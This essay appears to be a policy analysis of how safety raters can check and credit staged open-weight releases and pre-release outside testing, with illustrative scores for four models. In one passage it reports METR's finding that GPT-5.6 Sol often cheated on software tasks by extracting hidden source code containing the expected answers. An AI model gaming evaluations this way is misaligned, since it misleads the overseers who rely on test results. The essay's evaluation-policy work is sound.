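SaferAI, a non-profit that works on risk management, ranks companies' published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its own safety frameworks domain. They cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is responsible. A promise to stage releases could count under the third of these, which includes control over access to a model. But a company can have a good framework and ignore it, and a company without a framework gets no credit for a careful release. As of July, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had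 not published frameworks. Framework raters can now examine DeepSeek's rules of December 2026, which include a separate assessment of downloadable weights.

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, is a broader assessment of what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. Its last update before the summer index was in September 2025, after gpt-oss but before Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it could not cover the most informative recent releases. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch mainly as a record of companies' safety research.

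The index also has an indicator for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These commitments come close to a release gate, because signatories agree to set thresholds for severe risk and not to deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below them. For open weights, that should mean deciding before publication. Mistral signed but has not published a framework with its own thresholds, so a tracker that credited signatures would reward it for a gate that does not yet exist. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed a Chinese set of commitments that includes taking suitable safety measures in open-source projects. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic".

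Indexes that score models instead of companies are the least suited to crediting staged release and outside testing. AIR-Bench and the other benchmarks put the same questions to every model and score the answers. Outside testing may improve a model's score if the developer fixes what the testers find. If the testers find nothing, or the developer only delays publication, the model behaves the same and gets the same score. The RAND review of 37 model families avoids this problem because it looks at how developers evaluated each open-weight model before release.

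## How can a rater check that the steps happened?

Existing ratings depend heavily on what companies write about themselves in survey answers, model cards and launch posts. A typical claim is that independent experts tested a model before the developer published its weights. A rater can break this claim into parts: when each step took place, who had access and what kind, which checkpoint they tested, what they found, and whether the decision to publish depended on the findings. Public records can establish the dates and sometimes who the testers were. A rater usually has to decide whose account of the other parts to trust.

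### Dates

Commey's four dates (announcement, hosted access, weights and effective use) each need different evidence.

A launch post records what a company announced, but the company can edit the post later without changing the date at the top. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) is dated 15 July, yet it also covers Inkling-Small, which came out on 30 July according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Hugging Face says in the post that it added this material later, but other companies may not disclose their edits. A copy in a web archive, like the launch-day copy of the Kimi K3 post, shows what a post contained on a given day. Archives miss many pages, so a rater who follows a release should save copies too.

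Developers write their own API change logs, which show when they began hosting a model. A test result from an outside firm is better evidence that the model was running, although the firm may have had access before the public did. News reports also help if the rater allows for time zones. For example, Constantin reported the launch of K3.1 Pro on the evening of 23 October Universal Time, which was already 24 October in Beijing, and Maier gives the 24th as the launch date.

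The same thing happened with the weights. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reported their release at eight in the morning on 5 November, Beijing time. That was midnight at the end of 4 November in Universal Time, so Moonshot met its 4 November deadline in that time zone. A rater who mixed the two time zones could calculate a gap of eleven or thirteen days instead of twelve.

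Sites such as Hugging Face keep a history of uploaded files, and Moonshot's page for K3.1 Pro has a tab that shows it. But a developer can upload files privately and make them public later, so the upload date may be earlier than the publication date. Copies can also lose the history. The Hugging Face user xlr8harder, who runs an independent copy of Thinking Machines' model Inkling, warns that the site's duplication tool combines all earlier changes into a single entry. The best evidence of when a model was published is the original page, together with confirmation from someone who downloaded the files that day.

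The date of effective use is the hardest to establish because it differs between groups. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to 问舟, so an ordinary home computer can't run them. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 2 terabytes of processor memory, or 600 gigabytes for a compressed version. Other companies offer Inkling through APIs, according to the card, so people without the hardware can use it under a host's rules. But someone who wants to remove the safeguards at home may have to wait for a smaller version or cheaper equipment. Commey therefore advises updating the record when costs fall.

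### Who had access, and what kind

The weakest evidence of outside testing is a company's statement that unnamed outsiders did it, which is what xAI told the Future of Life Institute about Grok-4. A rater cannot ask an unnamed tester what happened. If the company names the tester, as Z.ai did, the tester can publicly contradict an invented or exaggerated claim. But the tester may keep quiet because it has signed a confidentiality agreement or hopes for more business.

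A tester's own confirmation is stronger evidence than the company's statement. Even one sentence from the tester makes it very unlikely that the company invented the test, but it doesn't show whether the tester had the model for an afternoon or a month. The strongest evidence is a report in which the tester describes what it received, how long it had, what it could not examine, and who could change the report's text.

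METR (2026) comes close to this in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. METR says it received API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the tests, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It also says the tests focused more on what the model can do than on whether it behaves as intended. The main omission is how long METR had the model.

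METR also discloses in the report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A rater shouldn't mark a report down for disclosing these limits, since other testers may work under the same terms without mentioning them.

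It also helps to have accounts from both the developer and the outside reviewer. For gpt-oss, OpenAI says in its model card that it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the table in METR's review adds up to eight. The difference is probably METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model dangerous, which METR counts as only partly met. The discrepancy is small, but it concerns the recommendation that mattered most for the release decision, and a rater who read only the model card would have missed it.

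A rater also needs to know what kind of work the outsiders did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Listing METR as an "external tester" for gpt-oss would overstate its role, because METR only reviewed OpenAI's methods.

### Which checkpoint

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so even an honestly conducted test may cover a version that is never released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives an example from a closed model. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

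Some companies try to close this gap. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had outside testers summarize their early findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tried to reproduce those findings on later versions, including the final one. This is good practice, but it leaves the developer to decide whether a finding still applies.

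With open weights there is a better method, because the published model is a set of files that anyone can compare with the tested ones. The comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. For a widely used method such as SHA-256, there is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The procedure has three steps:

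1. The tester receives the weights and calculates the hash of each file.
2. Before the developer publishes the model, the tester publishes the hashes or lodges them with someone who can vouch for the date.
3. After publication, anyone can download the files and repeat the calculation.

If the tester's hashes match those of the published files, the public has the same files as the tester. The tester has to publish its hashes before the weights are released, because afterwards it could calculate them from the public files. A hash does not reveal the weights, so publishing it gives away no technical secrets, but the tester's contract has to allow it.

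Recording a model's exact version takes little work. The xlr8harder copy of *Inkling*, for example, includes a 40-character identifier for the version its operator copied from Thinking Machines. But the operator made the copy after release, so the identifier shows which version the company published, not which version the company's four testers had examined.

Hashes are less useful when testers work through an API. The developer can give them a hash, but without the files they cannot check whether the server is running the model it came from. They can instead save a set of questions along with the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, then repeat the questions on the published weights. Close agreement would be good evidence that the two models are the same, though different hardware can cause small discrepancies. Testers also need to record which hosted version they used. Moonshot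 AI, for example, launched K3.1 Pro in ordinary and high-speed versions.

The hashes of the tested and published weights can differ even if the developer didn't swap the model. Thinking Machines published Inkling in two numerical formats, each with its own hashes, and a tester may have received only one format. A helpful-only version can never match, since the developer doesn't publish it. The tester could instead record the hash of the original weights and then remove the refusals itself.

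### What the testers found

A rater should read the tester's own interpretation of a result, because a single published number can hide a lot of uncertainty. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR estimated the length of software tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but a company could quote whichever one suited it.

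Anyone with enough hardware can also rerun the tests on open weights. If a developer reports that outside testers found little hacking ability, but other groups find a lot using similar methods and a similar budget, the original test was probably weak or misreported. A contradictory result is much weaker evidence of this if it depends on techniques invented a year later.

Moonshot compared the hacking ability of the released K3.1 Pro with that of a checkpoint trained without removing security data. In the test, as Maier describes it, a model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled version, and has three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw. Outsiders can now build a similar test and run it on the published weights. They can't repeat the comparison because the other checkpoint is not public, so the evidence that removing the data made a difference still comes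 only from Moonshot.

Retesting also can't show that an earlier test took place. Suppose a company falsely says that outsiders tested a model for a month and found nothing alarming. If the model is harmless, later tests will also find nothing alarming, so they won't reveal that the first test never happened.

### Whether the decision depended on the findings

This is the hardest part to check, because the evidence is mostly inside the company. A rater can first check whether the findings reached the people who decide on the release. For gpt-oss, there is some evidence that they did. OpenAI says in the model card that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the adversarial fine-tuning, and METR says that its recommendations went to the same group. Neither statement shows what the group would have done if the results had been worse.

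To show that the steps happened, a developer needs to have set its standard before it saw the results. METR would prefer companies to publish their thresholds and not adjust them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests sharing any updates with the public or outside reviewers before an evaluation begins. OpenAI did neither with its thresholds for gpt-oss.

A company that wants to keep its threshold secret could publish a hash of the document that sets it and release the document later. Outsiders could then confirm that the document had not changed. They would also need to know that the company had published only one such hash, since it could otherwise prepare several documents with different thresholds and reveal one that its model passed.

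Commey proposes that developers write a release memorandum that includes the conditions for reopening the decision, such as new foreign weights or a failure to deliver promised protections. A memorandum dated and published before the tests finished would be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. A postponement is weaker evidence than it looks, because launches are delayed for many reasons.

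### What laws and standards add

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a claim of outside testing in one of these reports more credible than the same claim in a blog post. But the law does not require developers to name the evaluators, and it lets them redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

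Many open-weight models will fall outside the law. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its clause on evaluators applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, many times what developers usually report.

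In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice must keep documentation about each model for at least ten years after its release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but the code only recommends publishing it. A regulator could therefore investigate a doubtful claim years later, while a rater would normally have to ask the company for a copy.

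Standards for evaluators can make a short statement more informative. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, issued best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. AISI hopes agreement between institutes will make evaluations easier to compare. China is not a member, so Chinese evaluators may follow different rules, and a rater would have to look at what they did instead of which standard they cite.

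In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors have more access to non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a very good report on an open-weight model today therefore depends partly on the developer's honesty.

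Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to include their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. This is more complicated for published weights because the files do not change. A correct measurement stays correct for the methods the tester used, even after a conclusion about risk based on it is out of date.

### When the results are secret

Almost nothing is public about some tests, including AISI's 2025 evaluations of open-weight models and many of CAISI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) says that several developers already share details of their own tests with government institutes. It also says that testing before release can be rushed, which is a good reason to let more people see the details.

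Institutes have reasons to keep their reports and tests secret. A report on how a model helps with biological weapons could be dangerous, and test questions lose their value if developers can train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats privacy as a problem for both sides, since developers also want to protect their models. It explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways for the two to work together without revealing the model or the tests.

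An institute could confirm a few facts without disclosing any findings: that it tested the model, on what dates, with what access, which hashes it recorded, and whether it delivered its results before the weights were published. A rater could ask for this in writing. If the institute declines to comment, the company's claim is neither confirmed nor refuted.

When a tester publishes only part of its work, readers need to know whether the missing part would change the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside four companies, states that METR redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Government institutes could add a similar statement to their summaries.

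### Two releases compared

The table applies these checks to Inkling and K3.1 Pro. "Confirmed" means that someone other than the developer has reported the fact or that anyone can check it. "Asserted" means that it comes only from the developer. "Unknown" means that the public sources are not enough to determine whether it is true.

| Part of the claim | Inkling | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Confirmed: 15 July 2026 | Confirmed: 23 October 2026 (24 October in Beijing) |
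| Hosted access | Confirmed: same day, through Tinker | Confirmed: same day |
| Weights | Confirmed: same day | Confirmed: 4 November (5 November in Beijing) |
| Effective use | Asserted: needs at least 600 GB of processor memory. Unknown: when particular groups could run it | Confirmed: about 1.4 TB even when compressed. Unknown: when particular groups could run it |
| Outside safety testers before the weights | Asserted: four named organisations | Unknown |
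| Their access | Asserted: early access. Unknown: depth and length | Unknown |
| Checkpoint tested | Unknown | Asserted: the released model is the one that scored 81% in Moonshot's own test |
| Safety findings | Asserted: no material increase in risk | Asserted: less hacking ability than without the data removal |
| Effect on the decision | Asserted: the tests supported publication. Unknown: what result would have stopped it | Asserted: the model met Moonshot's aim for hacking ability. Unknown: whether anything learned after launch could have stopped publication |

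Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) confirms that Inkling's weights and hosted fine-tuning were available at launch. The model card mentions external testing but does not name the testers. Thinking Machines named the four testers in a later post, but none of them appears to have published its own account.

TechNode confirms that the weights for K3.1 Pro were published. Franzen shows that an outside firm benchmarked the hosted model within two days of its launch, but the benchmark mainly tested ability, and no public evidence establishes that the hosted model and the published files were identical. "Unknown" in the table means that a rater has no evidence of outside safety testers, not that Moonshot had none.

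The evidence for Inkling-Small is slightly better than for the other two models in one respect, because Axios reported on 15 July, 15 days before release, that the weights would come out after testing. Thinking Machines therefore could not have made up the plan afterwards, but the report does not show which tests it ran in those 15 days. The four testers could still confirm much of the company's account if each wrote a page on what it received and when. It is too late for them to record a hash before release, but any that kept the files could compare them with the ones on Hugging Face.

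## What should earn credit, and how much?

Two Chinese developers handled hacking ability in opposite ways in 2026. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to get better at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then held the weights back for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Maier recounts that Moonshot traced K3.1 Pro's growing hacking ability to security material in its general training and removed that material before publishing the weights. Moonshot stated no safety purpose for waiting twelve days to publish them.

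Even with complete evidence, raters would need a rule for what earns points. A rater who rewards precautions before release would put Z.ai first, while one who looks at what each company did to its model might prefer Moonshot.

### Four possible rules

The simplest rule gives points for any delay or outside test. Dates and named testers are the easiest facts to check, and these precautions are still rare enough that even a clumsy first attempt may deserve encouragement. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, said GLM-5.3 was the first case Wagner knew of in which a Chinese lab publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Concordia works with Z.ai, the model's developer, so Wagner isn't neutral. Testing a harmless model is also useful practice, because a company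 that has arranged outside tests for one will find it easier to arrange them for a dangerous model. The drawback of this rule is that a delay made only to fit a launch schedule earns as much credit as a real precaution.

A stricter rule gives points only for steps that depend on a release gate, which is a written statement of what would stop a release. With a gate in writing, testers know what to look for and the public can tell whether the company kept its word. Writing one also costs much less than a month of expert testing. But a company can choose a gate that almost any model would pass.

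Moonshot's aim of staying behind the best closed models shows how lenient a release condition can be. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the closed models compared with K3 had their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. An open-weight model could score well below those closed models and still help attackers more than the public versions do. A rater therefore has to judge how strict the condition is before giving credit for it.

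Another option is to give credit only where the model is capable enough for the step to matter, so that scarce testers are free for the models that most need them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes the research this would take: deciding how informative an evaluation must be to be suitable, and finding out when a less burdensome one would be equally effective. But nobody knows that a model is weak at biology until someone has tested it. Developers could therefore start with a simple comparison between a helpful-only version of their model and the strongest downloadable models, and call in outside testers only if their model is nearly as capable as the others or more so.

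Finally, a rater could grade only the risk of the released model and give no separate credit for any of these steps. Moonshot's data removal would then count, and Z.ai could not earn credit for managing a danger it had trained into its model. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous training data one of the most durable defences, because users cannot reactivate an ability that a model never learned. Grading the risk would also show how little Moonshot's removal achieved. Constantin reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in the company's exploit test, so K3.1 Pro's 81% was a large increase even after the data removal.

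A rating based only on a model's risk still requires someone to estimate that risk, and outside tests are among the best evidence for doing so. Such a rating also rewards luck, because a careless developer whose model happens to be harmless would score well. Readers would learn nothing about how that developer might handle its next model.

### What two published proposals recommend

Özcan and colleagues would make the openness of a release depend on demonstrated safety. They expect open access to remain appropriate for most models. If a frontier model exceeds defined safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, they recommend letting only credentialed researchers download it and providing sandboxes for broader, lower-risk experiments. They think developers should withhold any model they cannot release safely.

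The paper is less demanding about outside testing. It calls for developers to meet current risk-assessment standards before releasing any model, and for government institutes to lead the work on thresholds and test methods, but it does not say outsiders must test each model. It also sets no minimum length for a stage, so a rater following its proposal would have no reason to give points for time alone. The paper dates from July 2025 and appeared again in February 2026, but it discusses gpt-oss only as a model OpenAI had yet to release.

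The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model to cause harm | Publishes them with documentation, then watches for harmful effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Stages the release, limits access to vetted researchers, auditors or particular uses, or hosts the model while evaluating whether to release the weights |
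| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line in an area such as biological threats | Suspends or postpones release until a new evaluation |

Tse and colleagues say that worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning are necessary before an open-weight release, and that auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal states. For models well below the frontier, they call for only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and community. Under their framework, developers should also repeat the affected tests whenever they change how they release a model. Moving K3.1 Pro from Moonshot's servers to a public download would be such a change.

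The framework gives no numerical boundaries between the zones. Developers are supposed to weigh together the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how much harm society can absorb, so two raters could easily put the same model in different zones.

The yellow zone also has a gap, because staging limits the risk only while the weights stay private, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that later publishes a yellow model should therefore be able to say what changed, for example that new tests moved the model to green or that defenders finished their repairs. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release but do not say what Z.ai learned in those two weeks. A rater could ask any developer that stages a release what it learned.

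### Fixed dates, weak models and ignored warnings

Kimi K3 is an example of a short delay with a fixed end. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a countdown to the release of the weights on 27 July. The countdown was still running with less than two days left, although the British and American institutes had already published their findings. The delay alone should earn no credit. Moonshot could earn credit for making the model available to testers, but only if it was prepared to postpone the release.

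If raters gave points for each day of delay, developers would soon find ways to add days. A company could announce a model in March that it had always expected to finish in June, then claim a three-month delay. It could also finish the model and let it sit untested. To discourage both, a rater could start counting only when outsiders get access, and give points for what the time produced, such as a test report or completed fixes.

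If a developer has shown that a model is weak and releases it without staging, a rater should mark the item "not applicable" and leave it out of the average. A score of zero would punish a harmless release and push small laboratories into pointless procedures. Full marks would let a company raise its average by publishing a dozen trivial models.

A low benchmark score isn't always enough to show that a model adds little risk. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation, or ability to handle several kinds of media could make existing dangers easier to exploit. A small model that runs on an ordinary laptop could add risk this way even though stronger models are available to people with a data centre.

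Suppose outside testers spend two months with a model's weights and conclude that it would help amateurs make a dangerous pathogen, but the developer publishes the weights anyway. The developer should not get full marks for testing. Yet scoring it below a company that never commissioned a test, on the grounds that it knew about the danger, would discourage companies from testing. A rater can avoid this by giving an untested model of similar capability the same low score as one that failed its test.

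A company that fears a bad result could also choose friendly testers, or hire five and name only the two that reported favorable results. A rater could require developers to register every tester when the work starts, disclose payments and other ties, and let each tester publish its own account. These rules would make it harder to hide a critical tester, but they would not embolden a tester that is reluctant to criticize the company.

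Even excellent testers can get a clean result because their access was shallow. Access can be limited unintentionally, as when Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the government tests of K3. The depth of access should therefore limit how much credit a test can earn. For weapons and hacking, a clean result should earn almost nothing if testers used only the ordinary interface, perhaps half credit if they tested a helpful-only version, and full credit if they could fine-tune the model or access its weights. For harm to vulnerable users, a test of the ordinary version could earn full credit.

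### Leaks and missing testers

After a leak, a developer should keep its credit for research and sensible precautions but earn no further credit for containment. Raters can also score its response. Tse and colleagues recommend that when a developer reclassifies a published model as red, the response should shift to the wider ecosystem, since nobody can reverse the release. The same advice fits a leak, after which the developer could, for example, warn hosting sites and likely targets.

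A small developer that cannot find an outside tester needs a better way to earn credit than documenting its request for one. The work on less burdensome but equally effective tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* suggests a partial solution. The developer could run a published test on a helpful-only version of its model, release the full results, and give outsiders a few weeks to challenge them before releasing the weights. This should earn less credit than a completed outside test but more than a documented request that was declined.

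This concession should not extend to a model that appears more dangerous than anything people can already download. Even a small developer should withhold the weights of such a model until someone competent has examined it. Few small developers are likely to be in this position, because training a model that strong usually takes a lot of money.

### What a closed developer does permanently

Developers that host their models and never publish the weights keep control over them. An open developer that hosts its model first has the same control for a few days or weeks, but AISI notes that it loses this control permanently when it publishes the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary and contrasts them with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models most capable of hacking.

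A short hosted period does little to contain a model whose weights are then published. If the model remains useful to attackers for two years, twelve days of hosting covers 1.6% of that time. It would also be strange to reward Z.ai for those twelve days of control and give OpenAI nothing for keeping control indefinitely. But if a rater gave points for every day of control, a developer that never publishes weights would always win, and the rating would mostly measure who publishes weights.

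Ratings should separate control over the weights from the decision to give it up. An open developer should earn no points for keeping control temporarily, since a closed developer keeps it permanently. It can earn points for using that time to make a better decision about publishing the weights, a decision the closed developer has not had to make. The rater would mark that item "not applicable" for a closed model. If the company later publishes the weights, as xAI did with Grok-2, the item would apply.

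Raters would still ask both developers the same questions about their hosted services, such as whether they detect misuse and act on it. The closed model could score better on a separate measure of current risk, because its developer can still switch it off. Open developers may rightly complain that a safety rating ignores the benefits of openness. Raters should tell readers about this omission instead of awarding safety points to make up for it.

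### Four releases under three rules

The scores below are the author's illustration, not a published rating. They apply three simple rules to releases described in earlier sections.

Under the any-step rule, a developer gets three points for delaying the weights for any reason and three for any outside safety testing or research before the full release. The gate rule multiplies those points by 1 if the developer published a condition in advance that could have stopped the release, by ½ if it set such a condition but kept it secret, and by 0 otherwise.

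Under the capability rule, the steps a model needed depend on how it compares with downloadable models. A model clearly stronger than any of them in some dangerous area needed both staged release and an outside test. A model about equal to the best of them needed only the outside test, and a clearly weaker one gets no score. The score is the points earned on the necessary steps divided by the points available for them. An asterisk marks a score that depends on missing evidence or on the developer's word.

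| Release | Delay | Outside test | Any-step rule | Gate rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3 | 3 | 6/6 = 100% | 6 × 0 = 0, or 0% | Clearly stronger in February 2019: 6/6 = 100% |
| gpt-oss | 3 | 3 | 6/6 = 100% | 6 × ½ = 3, or 50%* | About equal: 3/3 = 100% |
| Inkling | 0 | 3* | 3/6 = 50%* | 3 × 0 = 0, or 0%* | About equal: 3/3 = 100%* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 0* | 3/6 = 50%* | 3 × 0 = 0, or 0%* | About equal: 0/3 = 0%* |

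OpenAI's gpt-oss comes first or joint first under every rule, and K3.1 Pro comes last or joint last. The other two models' ranks depend on the rule. GPT-2 drops from joint first to joint last under the gate rule, because OpenAI never named a finding that would have stopped the release. Inkling is joint last under the first two rules but joint first under the capability rule, which doesn't penalise Thinking Machines for skipping a delay that was probably unnecessary.

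Under the gate rule, gpt-oss leads only because OpenAI told METR that it had secret thresholds. If a rater refused to count secret conditions, all four releases would score zero. Those scores may describe current practice fairly, but they would not help readers compare these companies.

K3.1 Pro's low scores depend heavily on missing evidence. No public source shows that outsiders tested its safety before the weights were released, so it gets zero for that step. If a competent tester provided proof of such testing, K3.1 Pro would rise to 100% under both the any-step and capability rules and tie for first place.

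Inkling's score could move just as far in the other direction. If its testers had only an ordinary chat interface, a rater who gave no credit for shallow access would cut its score to zero under every rule. But if Thinking Machines could show that it had privately set its standard before testing, Inkling would get 3 × ½ = 1.5 points under the gate rule, or 25%, and overtake GPT-2.

The capability rule can also raise a developer's score because its model is judged more dangerous. Test results conflict on whether Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than the best downloadable models, and the table lists it as about equal. If a rater decided that it was clearly stronger, the delay would count as a necessary step and Moonshot's score would rise from 0% to 3/6, or 50%. A rater can prevent this by giving points for a delay only if outsiders tested the model during it.

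Moonshot earns no credit under any of the three rules for removing the security data, which may have reduced the risk more than its twelve-day wait did. A rater should score changes like this separately and ask for the same kind of evidence, including a comparison with a version trained on the full data. Maier suggests asking other developers for that comparison too.

Total credit for pre-release steps should be modest. In the Future of Life Institute's index, a sensible maximum seems to be one letter grade in risk assessment, half for an outside test with deep enough access and half for a published gate that the developer respected. That is enough to make the work worthwhile for a company near a grade boundary. Publishing a model that failed its gate should lower the grade by more than one letter. Otherwise a company could test a dangerous model, publish it anyway and still end up with a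 better grade.
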